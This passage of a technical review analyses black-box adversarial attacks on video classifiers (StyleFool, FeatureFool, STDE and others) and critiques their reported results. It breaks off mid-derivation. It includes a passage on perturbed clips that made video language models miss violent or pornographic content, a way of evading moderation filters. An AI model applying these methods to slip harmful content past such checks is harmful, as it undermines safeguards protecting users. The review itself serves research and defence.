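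None of this involves motion, since VGG processes one frame at a time. Restyling can still change an action's label, possibly because many video networks rely more on static appearance than on movement. *A Deeper Dive Into What Deep Spatiotemporal Networks Encode* (2022) found this bias in most of the networks it examined, though some designs with separate, cross-connected streams for appearance and movement were better balanced. If this bias is why StyleFool works, the attack should work less well against the balanced designs, which the StyleFool experiments didn't include.

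### How StyleFool picks a style image

StyleFool takes its style images from frames of ordinary videos, because viewers notice the result when the style comes from an artist's painting. The attacker first reduces the opening frame of the clip to three color themes with a method called median cut. This method sorts the pixels by the color channel (red, green or blue) with the widest range of values, splits them at the median, and then does the same within the resulting groups until there are enough groups. The median color of each group is a theme. The attacker extracts three themes from each candidate style image in the same way.

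The attacker converts the color themes to hue, saturation and brightness and places them inside a cone with a radius of 50 units and a height of about 87. Distances in this cone match the color differences people see better than distances between red, green and blue values do. The color score is the sum of all nine distances between a theme of the clip and a theme of the image. For an untargeted attack, the attacker chooses the image with the lowest score.

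As written, this score doesn't quite reward matching colors. For a clip whose themes are black, mid-gray and white, a style image with the same three themes scores about 346, because the sum includes distances between different themes, such as black and white. A plain gray image scores about 260 and would be chosen instead. The rule favors muted images near the middle of the clip's palette, which probably suits the aim of an inconspicuous change.

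For a targeted attack, all candidates come from the target class, and the attacker also asks the victim model about them. The attacker repeats a candidate image until it fills a clip, submits that motionless clip and records the victim's confidence if the target class comes out on top, or zero if it doesn't. A high score means that the victim recognizes the action from a single still. The chosen image minimizes

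(sum of the nine color distances) + 10,000 · (1 − confidence).

The confidence part has far more weight than the color part. No two points in the cone are more than 100 units apart, so the color part cannot exceed 900, which is equivalent to only 0.09 of confidence. In practice, the rule first keeps the images that the victim model recognizes almost perfectly and then uses color to choose among them. Against C3D on UCF-101, this step took about 300 queries per clip, or 0.45% of the total.

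Under the stated threat model, the attacker has no access to the victim's training set. In the experiments, however, the style images come from a random 70% of the same dataset, which may well include clips the victim was trained on. An attacker who had to collect images elsewhere might find fewer with near-perfect confidence.

### Refinement, and what the 0.05 limit measures

After changing the clip's style, the attacker refines it with natural evolution strategies, using 64 noisy copies per round. The two versions of the attack run in opposite directions.

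An untargeted attack starts from the stylized clip z. If the victim already misclassifies it, the attack ends after one query. Otherwise, the attacker changes the clip step by step to reduce the victim's confidence in the correct label, and stops when the predicted label changes.

As in V-BAD, a targeted attack starts from a video of the target class and keeps the target label throughout. StyleFool starts from the video that the style image came from and moves it toward the stylized clip until the largest difference from z falls to 0.05. Stylization therefore provides the end point, which should be easier to reach if it shares features with the target class.

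In both cases the rule is ‖x_adv − z‖∞ ≤ 0.05, where z is the stylized clip. Only the content loss limits how far z can be from the original clip. V-BAD also has a limit of 0.05, but Jiang and colleagues measure it from the original clip, so the same limit allows very different changes to the original.

The StyleFool paper reports average signal-to-noise ratios between clips, which convert to a typical (root-mean-square) change per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1. The approximate changes for C3D on UCF-101 are below.

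| Clips compared | Targeted | Untargeted |
|---|---|---|
| V-BAD: original and final | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| StyleFool: stylized and final | 0.03 | 0.005 |
| StyleFool: original and final | 0.22 | 0.15 |

In total, StyleFool changes the video five to six times as much as V-BAD does. In the untargeted attack, nearly all of this change comes from stylization, and the refinement by queries adds almost nothing a viewer could see.

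### StyleFool against V-BAD

Cao and colleagues attacked 100 clips from each dataset under the usual query limit. StyleFool succeeded on every clip in every setting. V-BAD succeeded on every clip in the untargeted attacks and on 85% to 100% of clips in the targeted ones. The table shows the average number of queries, counting each failed run at the query limit, so the figures marked "over" are minimums.

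| Victim and dataset | V-BAD, targeted | StyleFool, targeted | V-BAD, untargeted | StyleFool, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | over 117,053 | 65,066 | 12,646 | 3,811 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | over 56,767 | 35,232 | 4,083 | 1,526 |
| I3D, UCF-101 | over 56,680 | 30,876 | 10,437 | 6,643 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 42,508 | 23,556 | 3,447 | 2,013 |

On average, StyleFool needed 43% fewer queries for targeted attacks and 53% fewer for untargeted ones. StyleFool's refinement step comes from a plain image attack, which the team also extended to video. This extended attack is probably the fairest control for the effect of style, because it runs the same kind of search without stylization. In targeted attacks against C3D on UCF-101, it succeeded on 62% of clips and needed more than 209,847 queries on average.

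Against C3D on UCF-101, more than half of the stylized clips were misclassified before any refinement. If half took a single query, the other half must have averaged about 7,600, so hardly any clip took close to the overall average of 3,811. Even the other half averaged fewer queries than V-BAD, so the reduction in queries doesn't come only from the clips that were misclassified immediately.

It is less clear how much of the reduction in queries comes from style and how much from allowing a larger change. When Cao and colleagues raised StyleFool's own limit from 0.05 to 0.10, the average for targeted attacks on C3D and UCF-101 fell from 65,066 queries to 25,054. At 0.20 it was 6,553, though by then viewers could see the starting video showing through. V-BAD would surely also need fewer queries with a looser limit. A run of V-BAD with a total change as large as StyleFool's would separate the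 two explanations, but the comparison doesn't include one.

A second experiment in the paper has the same problem. Cao and colleagues argue that stylized clips transfer between networks better than clips optimized against a substitute classifier, because stylizing matches feature distributions. To test this, they started the refinement against C3D from clips that V-BAD had made to fool I3D. Targeted attacks on UCF-101 then took 130,116 queries on average, twice as many as StyleFool needed and more than V-BAD needed when it attacked C3D directly, so starting from the I3D clips saved no queries. But those clips differed from the originals by at most 0.05, and a larger change might have transferred better whether or not it matched any distribution.

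The figures also depend a lot on the model being attacked. In the original V-BAD experiments, an untargeted attack on I3D and UCF-101 took 3,642 queries on average, fewer than StyleFool's 6,643. When the StyleFool team reran V-BAD, it took 10,437. The two teams used differently trained versions of I3D and clips of different lengths. Comparing the attacks within the StyleFool paper is more reliable than comparing figures across papers, but other groups haven't yet confirmed its result. Plinskiy and colleagues include StyleFool among the 14 attacks in VCR-Bench, which should make a rerun easy, although their published tables give no separate StyleFool result.

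The attacks also differ in computing time. In the targeted attack on C3D and UCF-101, StyleFool took 10 minutes plus 21 to 28 for the style transfer, while V-BAD took 38. For untargeted attacks StyleFool was slower, taking 2 minutes plus the style transfer, compared with 6 minutes for V-BAD. An attacker who pays per query will prefer StyleFool, but one who is short of computing time may not.

### Does the choice of style matter?

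To find out what the selection rule contributes, Cao and colleagues repeated the attack on C3D with four ways of choosing a style image. They used 25 clips from each dataset, and all the attacks succeeded. These are the average numbers of queries for targeted attacks.

| Choice of style image | UCF-101 | HMDB-51 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 52,285 | 37,232 |
| Color only | 77,642 | 49,227 |
| Confidence only | 55,534 | 43,575 |
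| Color and confidence | 44,096 | 31,894 |

Their explanation is that an image chosen for color alone barely shifts the victim's output, so the attack needs more queries, while an image chosen for confidence moves the clip toward the target class. The first part fits the table, as color alone needed 48% more queries than a random choice on UCF-101. The second part doesn't fit, because choosing by confidence alone was slightly worse than choosing at random on UCF-101 and 17% worse on HMDB-51. It looks good only when compared with color alone. The explanation also doesn't account for the last row, where adding color to confidence saved 21% of queries on UCF-101 even though color by itself was harmful.

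Alternatively, the style image may matter partly because it determines the starting video. A starting video with similar colors is closer to the destination, and one that the victim model classifies with high confidence can change more before it loses its label. A starting video with both properties would be best. This doesn't explain why matching color alone would do worse than chance, unless the images that match in color tend to be weak examples of the target class. An experiment that varied the style image and the starting video separately could settle the question.

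These differences may also come mostly from which clips were sampled. The last row uses the same method, victim and dataset as the main experiment, yet it averages 44,096 queries, compared with 65,066 in the main experiment. So a different sample of clips can change the average by about 21,000 queries, far more than the 8,189 between a random choice and the full rule. Only the increase from using color alone is larger than 21,000, and only slightly.

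The untargeted results add to the doubt. Choosing by color reduced the average number of queries from 2,837 to 2,228 on UCF-101 and from 1,236 to 937 on HMDB-51. If color matching left the victim's output unchanged, it should have made these attacks harder too.

The experiment does show that StyleFool doesn't need a carefully chosen style to succeed within the query limit. The choice may matter more for appearance. In the paper's examples, random styles produced weird colors and textures, and choosing a style by confidence alone turned leaves blue.

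### LocalStyleFool: restyling chosen regions

StyleFool applies one style image to the whole frame, so even a well-chosen style can look wrong in places. For example, a green background in the style image can give an actor green skin. Cao, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to avoid this in *LocalStyleFool* by restyling separate regions, each with its own source of style.

The attacker first runs the Segment Anything Model, a public network that divides a picture into objects and surfaces, on the first frame. This works poorly on the small frames that C3D and I3D take, so the attacker segments the full-resolution video before shrinking it. Each region p then gets a score

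L(p) = (1 − α)·L_grad(p) + α·L_area(p).

The first term estimates how much the region matters for classification by adding up the region's values in a heat map from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to show which parts of a picture influenced a network's output. The gradients come from a public image classifier, so this step needs no queries to the victim. The second term is the region's area. The attacker rescales both terms to between 0 and 1, then takes regions from best to worst until they cover a set share of the frame.

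The style comes from another video, which for a targeted attack is the one in the target class with the highest confidence. The attacker segments and ranks its first frame in the same way, and then pairs the regions by rank, so that the top region of one frame supplies the style for the top region of the other. The style loss compares a separate Gram matrix for each pair:

L_style = Σₖ Σₚ (1/Cₖ²) · ‖Gₖ,ₚ(s) − Gₖ,ₚ(z)‖².

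Here Gₖ,ₚ uses only the features inside region p. A Gram matrix sums over positions, so doubling a region's area while keeping its texture the same doubles the entries. The formula doesn't correct for this, so in principle it penalizes a difference in size as if it were a difference in style.

An extra loss discourages distortions that would look unnatural in a photograph. A second public network, the Track Anything Model, follows the chosen regions from frame to frame so that the new texture moves with its object. The query-based refinement is much the same as in StyleFool.

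Cao and colleagues tested both attacks on 150 clips. They added the Kinetics-700 dataset and another victim model, R3D, which is a video version of a popular image network. All the attacks succeeded, with these average query counts.

| Victim and dataset | StyleFool, targeted | LocalStyleFool, targeted | StyleFool, untargeted | LocalStyleFool, untargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 73,104 | 70,425 | 3,676 | 3,575 |
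| I3D, UCF-101 | 32,074 | 33,472 | 6,557 | 7,052 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 38,804 | 41,833 | 2,032 | 2,438 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 24,078 | 23,174 | 2,290 | 1,614 |
| R3D, Kinetics-700 | 19,204 | 17,098 | 724 | 598 |
| I3D, Kinetics-700 | 24,573 | 25,307 | 1,536 | 1,298 |

LocalStyleFool needed fewer queries in seven of the twelve comparisons, about what one would expect if the two attacks were equally efficient. On average, 53% of its clips fooled the victim classifier straight after stylization in untargeted attacks, and a little over 8% did in targeted ones. The untargeted figure is close to StyleFool's, so an attacker doesn't seem to need to restyle the whole frame.

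R3D misclassified 81.3% of the restyled Kinetics-700 clips before any refinement. LocalStyleFool takes the low query counts on this dataset as evidence that restyling a video at high resolution helps the attack. But StyleFool also needed only 724 queries there, so the dataset and the model may just be easier to attack. R3D labels only 63.1% of the test clips correctly, and with 700 classes, there are many similar ones a clip could be mistaken for.

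LocalStyleFool's clips look more natural than StyleFool's. In a survey with 97 valid responses, viewers rated the naturalness of clips from 1 to 5, giving averages of 3.06 for StyleFool, 3.45 for LocalStyleFool and 3.60 for unaltered clips. The ratings for consistency within and between frames were 3.24, 3.65 and 3.92. The label-only patch attack by Jiang and colleagues scored 2.32 for naturalness and 1.91 for consistency, but it averaged only 2,910 queries for targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101. LocalStyleFool thus removes most of the visible damage that StyleFool does, with about the same number of queries, but style attacks in general still need far more queries than patch attacks.

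A smaller test on 50 UCF-101 clips compared the full region score with using area or the heat map alone. Choosing regions by area alone increased the average number of queries by over 12%, since a large region may have little to do with the action. Choosing by the heat map alone sometimes selected regions so small that restyling them had hardly any effect.

### FeatureFool: one pattern and no queries

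If half of all restyled clips succeed at once, an attacker might be able to skip refinement. Cao and colleagues tried a version of this in a pilot study in the StyleFool paper. They reported that, with no queries allowed, about 75% of a small batch of stylized clips fooled the victim classifier. In *FeatureFool*, Tang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) pursue the same goal without style transfer.

The attack requires a public video classifier, called the source network, and an unrelated video. The attacker estimates the optical flow of that video and picks the frame with the most movement. Guided backpropagation then traces the source network's output back to the pixels of that frame, keeping only positive influences at each layer. This produces a map of the details that most strongly support the network's label, often resembling a glowing outline of the figures. The attacker multiplies the map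 by a strength α, trims it to a fixed limit and adds it to every frame of the clip to be disguised. This gives the clip traces of evidence for a different action without any optimization.

At a strength of 0.4, FeatureFool fooled C3D and I3D on 70% to 74% of clips from UCF-101, HMDB-51 and Kinetics-400, with 100 clips per dataset. In these tests, the source network had the same architecture and training dataset as the victim. The paper describes only one trained network for each combination, so the source and the victim were probably the same network, which would have given the attacker access to the victim's gradients. Tests in which the two differ are fairer. The success rate was 64% to 68% with a different architecture and 64% to 70% with a different training dataset.

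Those rates are surprisingly high for such a simple method. The optimized transfer attacks by Wei and colleagues and by Kim and colleagues reached 44.8% and 52.0% on UCF-101 against unseen networks. Part of the reason may be that the classifiers FeatureFool attacks are weak. Its I3D is 61.7% accurate on UCF-101 and 47.9% on HMDB-51, and a network that makes so many mistakes may get many of its correct clips right only by a narrow margin.

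The strength of the pattern matters a lot, as the results for C3D on UCF-101 show. The typical change per pixel value is again a rough conversion from the reported signal-to-noise ratio. Structural similarity is a standard measure of how alike two pictures look, and it equals 1 when they are identical.

| Strength α | Success rate | Typical change per value | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
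| 0.1 | 27% | 0.02 | 0.92 |
| 0.4 | 70% | 0.04 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 88% | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 96% | 0.16 | 0.30 |

At a strength of 0.4, FeatureFool changes the video about as much as V-BAD does, which succeeded in 100% of untargeted attacks but needed thousands of queries. At full strength, it changes the video about as much as untargeted StyleFool does and fools the victim far more often than stylization alone. The second comparison favors FeatureFool, however, because its source network was so similar to the victim.

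Tang and colleagues also tested the parts of the method. Using a random frame instead of the one with the most movement lowered the success rate on C3D and UCF-101 from 70% to 53%, but a random video worked about as well as one selected for its similarity to the clip under attack. The classifier may therefore be reacting to any strong outline laid over the picture and not to evidence for a particular action. The team compared the pattern with two other kinds of network-generated map, but an ordinary line drawing of the same strength would be a more informative control.

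FeatureFool is untargeted and has no second step for the roughly 30% of clips on which it fails, whereas StyleFool can continue with queries. The two approaches could be combined by starting from FeatureFool's pattern and refining it with queries.

The FeatureFool experiments come closer to content moderation than the other style work does. The researchers altered 60 clips of violence, crime and pornography and asked two video language models, which answer questions about a video in words, whether the clips contained such content. On average, VideoLLaMA2 missed it 76.25% of the time and ShareGPT4Video 71.25%. The paper doesn't report how often the models missed the same content in unaltered clips. That rate was probably low, because a rival attack that pastes in a patch left them wrong only 11% to 13% of the time. The figures for some other rivals are harder to trust. For example, the reported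 success rates of 44% and 33% on the 20 pornographic clips would mean 8.8 and 6.6 clips. FeatureFool's own percentages do correspond to whole numbers of clips, but each category has only 20, so a single clip changes the category's rate by five percentage points.

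## Patches placed by random search and evolution

StyleFool and FeatureFool change nearly every pixel of a clip. A patch attack leaves most pixels alone and replaces a small area outright. If M is a mask with the value 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and δ is the picture that fills the patch, the altered clip is

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · δ,

where the dots stand for multiplication pixel by pixel. The attacker has to choose the patch's position, its shape, its fill (usually called its texture) and the frames that carry it. A frame of 112 by 112 pixels contains about 40 million possible rectangles, and filling even a 24 by 24 square means setting 1,728 color values. Every method therefore fixes some of these choices in advance and searches over the rest.

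Researchers later adapted two image attacks, *Adv-watermark* and *Sparse-RS*, to video. *Adv-watermark* (Jia and Cao, 2020) takes a ready-made logo and searches for the position and transparency at which it fools the classifier. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixes the size of a square and searches for its position and colors. STDE (spatial-temporal differential evolution), the label-only video attack by Jiang and colleagues, copies the patch's contents from another video and searches for the patch's position, shape and frames.

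### Why a small area can decide the label

A convolutional network turns a picture into a grid of features, each of which depends on one region of the picture, called its receptive field. In ResNet-50, a common image classifier, each receptive field measures 483 by 483 pixels (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020, *PatchGuard*). That is more than twice the width of a standard 224-pixel input, so a small patch lies inside the receptive fields of most features. The patch has less influence on features centered far from it.

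The network then averages the evidence over the grid, and an average doesn't limit how much a single place can contribute. Suppose the grid has 49 places. At 46 of them the evidence favors the correct label by 2 points, and at the 3 nearest the patch it favors a wrong label by 40. The totals are 92 points for the correct label and 120 for the wrong one, so the patch makes the network choose the wrong label even though only 6% of the grid favors it.

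In an experiment on ten ImageNet classes, Xiang and colleagues attacked ResNet-50 with patches covering 3% of the pixels. The share of grid locations that favored a wrong label rose from 15.3% to 56.4%, while the network misclassified 99.1% of the images. Nearly half of the grid still supported the correct label, but the patches had produced extremely large values for the wrong one.

Video networks with filters that span several frames have receptive fields that extend over time as well as space, so a patch in one frame can affect features centered on neighboring frames. That may be why STDE can leave some frames unpatched. The argument about averaging fits I3D better than the original C3D, which passes its last features through fully connected layers instead of averaging them.

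### Adv-watermark: one logo, three numbers

Adv-watermark blends a logo or a line of text into a picture. Where the watermark has the pixel value w and the picture has h, the result is

(α·w + (255 − α)·h) / 255.

Jia and Cao let α range from 100 to 200, which makes the watermark 39% to 78% opaque. A dark watermark pixel of 40 over a bright picture pixel of 200 gives 137 at the lowest opacity and 75 at the highest. The logo and its size are fixed, so the attacker searches only over the row, column and α for the combination that most reduces the victim model's confidence in the correct label.

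The search keeps a population of such combinations. Starting from each one, the attacker searches locally for a nearby minimum, jumps a random distance away, searches locally again and keeps the lower of the two minima. After a few jumps, the attacker forms a child by taking each of the three numbers from the new minimum with probability 0.9 and from the old combination otherwise. The child replaces its parent only if it lowers the victim's confidence. Jia and Cao call this basin hopping evolution. They added the population because plain basin hopping, which follows a single combination, usually got stuck.

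The advantage over plain basin hopping is greater for small logos, which need the right spot, because a huge logo works almost anywhere. With university logos covering 4/9 of the picture, average success over five image networks was 97%, compared with 96% for the plain version. With logos covering 1/16, it was 69% compared with 61%. Jia and Cao say they randomly selected their 1,000 test images and don't mention removing those that the networks already misclassified, so some of these successes may be errors the networks would have made without the logo.

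A ready-made logo gives a classifier little evidence for any particular class, so it suits targeted attacks poorly. Cao and colleagues add that transparency weakens the attack when the area is small, and weakens it more on video.

### Sparse-RS: squares that change color

Random search needs no gradient. The attacker proposes a random change, queries the victim and keeps the change if the loss falls. For an untargeted attack, Croce and colleagues use the margin

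L = (score of the correct label) − (highest score of any other label),

which drops below zero when the label flips. The attacker therefore needs the runner-up's score as well as the top one, and a targeted attack uses the scores of all classes. This is more access than V-BAD and StyleFool assume.

The patch version of Sparse-RS starts with randomly placed squares inside the patch. Each color channel is either fully on or fully off, which allows eight colors. Each query then tests either moving the whole patch or recoloring a square inside it. The moves and the squares shrink during the search, and near the end the attacker changes one color channel at a time. Large early changes suit a patch because its pixels may take any value.

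On 224 by 224 ImageNet images, a patch of 20 by 20 pixels (0.8% of the area) fooled a VGG network on 87.8% of images and a ResNet on 79.5% within 10,000 queries. A competing method that estimated gradients succeeded on 55.1% and 40.6% with patches of the same size. Croce and colleagues argue that random search suits the problem because the patch's position is discrete. For targeted attacks, they allowed 40 by 40 pixels (3.2% of the area) and 50,000 queries, and succeeded on 72.7% and 55.6% of images. An attacker with access to the gradients reached 99.4% and 94.8%, so most of the targeted failures come from the search rather than the patch's size.

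They also computed universal patches, each meant to force one chosen label on any picture. Patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image area, made VGG output the chosen label on 70.8% of unseen images when placed at random positions. Changing a few percent of a picture can therefore be enough to produce a chosen label, at least for an image classifier that returns its scores.

Adv-watermark and Sparse-RS do much worse when the attacker sees only the classifier's labels and not its scores, because both searches rely on small improvements in the scores. When Jiang and colleagues ran them on video classifiers with labels alone, Adv-watermark succeeded on 10% to 49% of clips in untargeted attacks, depending on the victim model and dataset, and Sparse-RS on 27% to 64%. In targeted attacks, Sparse-RS succeeded on 1% to 7%.

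### STDE: start with success, then shrink

STDE avoids this problem by working backward, as the heuristic attack by Wei and colleagues does. It starts with a patch so large that the label is already wrong and then shrinks it. The attacker can compute the patch's area without querying the victim model, and needs the model's label only to check that the attack still works. *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) develops the same idea for still images in an attack called DevoPatch.

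The patch works like a window onto another video. Inside the rectangle, the viewer sees the pixels that a video of the target class has at the same place and in the same frame:

x_adv = (1 − M) · x + M · x_tar.

The attacker therefore doesn't need to search for the fill. For each frame, the attacker stores four whole numbers for the upper left and lower right corners of a rectangle, and a yes/no mark for whether the rectangle appears in that frame. A 16-frame clip needs 64 whole numbers and 16 marks, compared with 602,112 pixel values.

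The search begins with 15 candidates. For each, the attacker randomly picks a rectangle's upper left corner from the first 40% of the frame's height and width, and its lower right corner from the last 40%. The average rectangle covers 36% of its frame. A targeted attack puts rectangles in 70% of the frames, so an average draw covers about a quarter of the clip. If the victim doesn't output the target label, the attacker draws again. After 11 failures, the rectangles expand to fill their frames, and after 12, every frame has one, which leaves practically nothing of the original clip. Jiang and colleagues use only target videos that the victim classifies correctly, so by then the candidate is a correctly labeled video of the target class.

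Each candidate then gets a fitness, and lower is better:

g(x_adv) = ‖x − x_adv‖₀ − λ·I_t if the victim returns the target label, and ∞ otherwise.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong label. The first term counts changed values, so replacing a pixel normally adds 3, one for each color channel. The second term rewards patches that overlap from frame to frame. To compute I_t, the attacker counts how many frames have a patch at each position in the picture, then adds up the counts greater than one.

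With λ = 1, as in the experiments, a replaced pixel adds a penalty of 2 if another frame has a patch at the same position and 3 if none does. Two coinciding patches of 140 pixels each have a total penalty of 560, while two patches of 100 pixels each that don't overlap have a penalty of 600. The search would choose the larger pair, so it doesn't strictly minimize the area. The rationale for favoring overlap is that a patch that stays in place shows more of the target action's movement. In tuning tests on C3D, the overlap term reduced the average targeted area from 21.5% to 20.7% and left the untargeted area at 3.58%. Raising λ to 1.5 brought the targeted area back to 21.4%, so the gain may be chance.

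### One step of the evolution

To make a new candidate, the attacker takes the best one so far and two others, i and j, drawn at random. Mutation combines their corners P and frame marks K:

P_new = P_best + γ·(P_i − P_j),

K_new = K_best AND (K_i OR K_j).

Jiang and colleagues set γ to 1. The table shows one step for a six-frame clip and includes only the first frame's rectangle.

| | Top | Left | Bottom | Right | Marks for frames 1 to 6 |
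|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate | 20 | 30 | 60 | 70 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 |
| Candidate i | 24 | 33 | 58 | 72 | 1 0 1 1 0 0 |
| Candidate j | 21 | 31 | 62 | 73 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 |
| After mutation | 23 | 32 | 56 | 69 | 1 0 0 1 0 0 |
| After crossover | 22 | 32 | 57 | 69 | 1 1 0 1 0 0 |

Candidates i and j differ by +3, +2, −4 and −1. Adding these differences to the best candidate shrinks its rectangle from 1,600 pixels to 1,221. With other candidates, the rectangle could just as easily have grown. As the population converges, the differences between candidates get smaller, and so do the steps.

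Mutation treats the frame marks less evenly, because it can remove frames but never add one that the best candidate lacks. A frame stays marked only if the best candidate and at least one of the other two, i and j, mark it, so in this example four marked frames become two. If i and j each mark a given frame with probability 0.7, independently of each other, mutation keeps a frame from the best candidate 91% of the time. At 0.3, it keeps the frame only 51% of the time. Mutation is therefore more likely to drop a frame as the candidates mark fewer frames, unless they have come to mark the same ones.

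Crossover works against this. The attacker randomly adds −1, 0 or 1 to each corner value and flips one randomly chosen frame mark in an untargeted attack or two in a targeted one. In the table, the flip restores frame 2. When only 3 of 16 frames are marked, a random flip adds a frame 81% of the time. The attacker then uses one query to check whether the new candidate still gets the wanted label. If it does, and its fitness is lower than that of the worst candidate in the population, it replaces that candidate.

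### What STDE achieved

Jiang and colleagues attacked one clip from each class of UCF-101 and Kinetics-400. They targeted three models: a C3D, a non-local network (NL), which relates distant parts of a clip to one another, and a temporal pyramid network (TPN), which is designed for actions performed at different speeds. They cite work by Hara, Kataoka and Satoh on 3D residual networks for the C3D, not the paper by Tran and colleagues, so it may differ from the C3D in other attack papers. STDE succeeded on every clip. The patch areas below are averages over all frames, including those without a patch.

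| Victim and dataset | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted area | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF-101 | 4.06% | 2,600 | 18.70% | 2,700 |
| NL, UCF-101 | 0.70% | 2,620 | 9.33% | 2,820 |
| TPN, UCF-101 | 3.64% | 2,730 | 9.41% | 2,850 |
| C3D, Kinetics-400 | 2.06% | 1,800 | 26.10% | 8,310 |
| NL, Kinetics-400 | 1.03% | 2,783 | 7.02% | 3,751 |
| TPN, Kinetics-400 | 6.14% | 2,798 | 20.00% | 3,677 |

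The meaningful result for STDE is the area its patches cover. Its 100% success rate is almost uninformative about the attacked classifiers, because STDE can fall back on the whole target video. Even a perfect classifier would switch labels somewhere between the original clip and that video, and STDE would count the switch as a success.

This also complicates the comparison with other attacks. Jiang and colleagues gave each of the other attacks a fixed area, roughly equal to STDE's average or larger, while STDE had no maximum. If STDE needed 5% of one clip and 32% of another, it would have two successes at an average of 18.5%, but an attack with a fixed 18.5% might fail on the harder clip. A fair comparison would require the share of clips that STDE fools within a given area.

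The most useful comparison is with an attack that places patches by reinforcement learning, because Jiang and colleagues filled its patches from the same target videos that STDE uses. In targeted attacks, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded on 52% to 83% of clips and used 12,617 to 27,729 queries on average. STDE's search therefore seems to contribute something beyond the fill, although the comparison still favors STDE because its patches have no maximum area.

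The reported query counts may also be lower than an attacker would need. As described, STDE stops only when the fitness falls below a small threshold or the queries run out, yet targeted attacks with a limit of 50,000 queries used only a few thousand on average. For DevoPatch, Chen and colleagues count queries only until the patch reaches its smallest area, and STDE's figures probably follow the same convention. An attacker can't know at that point that no smaller patch will be found, so they would have to keep querying for a while or stop early with a larger patch.

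Selecting frames helped most in targeted attacks. Against NL on Kinetics-400, it reduced the area from 18.4% to 7.0%. The effect was smaller in untargeted attacks, and for TPN on UCF-101 the area rose from 3.47% to 3.64%.

All three victim models in the STDE experiments use convolutions. On still images, DevoPatch's untargeted attacks had to cover an average of 10.0% of the picture to fool a ResNet and 13.8% to fool a vision transformer. Chen and colleagues suggest that the transformer limits the effect of a local change because it cuts the picture into separate blocks. A video transformer might therefore also need larger patches, but STDE wasn't tested on one.

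### When the patch becomes the content

Cao and colleagues object that targeted patches covering 18.70% of the clip remove too much of its meaning, and Tang and colleagues write that STDE's patches interfere with a viewer's understanding. Both teams were presenting rival attacks that use smaller logos. The 18.70% figure is also one of six, and the others range from 7.0% to 26.1%. But if half the frames carry a patch, an average of 18.7% means the patch is large, covering 37% of each of those frames.

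Jiang and colleagues can respond that the patches mostly avoid the salient region. By their measure, targeted patches against C3D on UCF-101 cover 7.2% of it. Their picture-quality scores are less relevant because they come from untargeted attacks, which use much smaller patches. Viewers in the LocalStyleFool survey found STDE's clips less natural than restyled ones.

A more serious problem than the patch's appearance is that the classifier's new answer may be correct. Suppose STDE pastes footage of billiards into a clip of surfing and the classifier answers "billiards". If the inserted footage is large enough to recognize, "surfing" and "billiards" are both correct, but the classifier can return only one label.

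When Jiang and colleagues filled the patches with random noise or a plain color instead of that footage, targeted attacks couldn't find a starting candidate. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem on images, where plain colors almost never produced the target label. In untargeted attacks, plain colors worked on practically every image but had to cover 13.5% to 15.3% of the picture, compared with 10.0% for patches filled with natural images. So covering up the original content is often enough to change a label, but an attacker who wants a particular label needs patches that contain evidence for that class.

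The small colored patches of Sparse-RS show that that evidence doesn't have to be recognizable footage. Chen and colleagues' targeted attack covers about 25% of a picture, which they describe as a lower bound for a targeted attack that has access only to labels. Their result shows that 25% is enough for this search with this fill, but it doesn't establish a lower bound, because a smaller patch might also work.

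Untargeted patches against NL on UCF-101 cover 0.7% of the clip on average, too little to change what a person would call the action. If a patch of target footage fills every frame, the target label is correct and there is no attack. For cases between these extremes, researchers could ask people to name the main action in the altered clips. If most viewers still answer "surfing" and the classifier outputs "billiards", the classifier is wrong. Researchers could also paste the same amount of target footage at random positions. If that fooled the classifier nearly as often, the result would depend more on the footage than on the search.

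Whether a large patch counts as a real attack also depends on what the classifier is for. An action classifier has to choose one label, so the correct choice becomes unclear when a patch adds a prominent second action. A moderation filter has to detect whether a clip contains violence, and a patch showing billiards doesn't change the correct answer as long as the violence remains visible, so fooling the filter would be a real attack even with a large patch.

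## Reinforcement learning for placing patches and choosing frames

Reinforcement learning lets an attacker use the results of earlier trials to guide later ones, whereas random search only keeps or discards each trial. The attacker samples a patch position from a probability distribution, called the policy, then queries the victim model and computes a reward from its output. The attacker then updates the policy so that positions that earned high rewards become more likely. The same procedure can be used to choose which frames to change or which texture to put in a patch.

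### From choices to probabilities

V-BAD and StyleFool estimate a gradient by changing pixel values slightly and comparing the victim model's outputs. This doesn't work for many of a patch attacker's choices because they are discrete. A patch can appear in frame 7 or frame 8 but not between them, and neighboring textures in a list may have nothing in common. Reinforcement learning can instead adjust the probability of each choice. For example, the probability of choosing frame 7 can rise from 0.50 to 0.51, and the average reward changes smoothly with it.

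Let π(a) be the probability of choice a, θ the parameters that set these probabilities, and R(a) the reward. The average reward is

J(θ) = Σₐ π(a) · R(a).

As with natural evolution strategies, only the probabilities depend on the parameters, and the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π. This gives

∇J = Σₐ π(a) · R(a) · ∇log π(a) = E[R(a) · ∇log π(a)].

The victim's own gradient appears nowhere in this formula. The attacker makes N draws and uses the average

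(1/N) · Σₙ (R(aₙ) − b) · ∇log π(aₙ)

as the direction in which to change θ. This is REINFORCE, an algorithm that R. J. Williams published in 1992. The number b is a baseline, usually a recent average of the rewards. Subtracting a fixed b leaves the expected update unchanged, because the probabilities always add up to one and their gradients therefore add up to zero.

Suppose the patch can go on the left or the right of the frame, and the probability of the left is p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). At the start, θ = 0 and p = 0.5. The reward is ln(1 − c), where c is the victim's confidence in the correct label. A patch on the left lowers c to 0.4, for a reward of ln 0.6 = −0.51. A patch on the right leaves c at 0.9, for a reward of ln 0.1 = −2.30. The derivative of log π with respect to θ is 1 − p = 0.5 for the left and −p = −0.5 for the right.

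The attacker draws each side once and uses the average reward, −1.41, as the baseline. The left did better than the baseline by 0.90 and the right did worse by 0.90, so the update is

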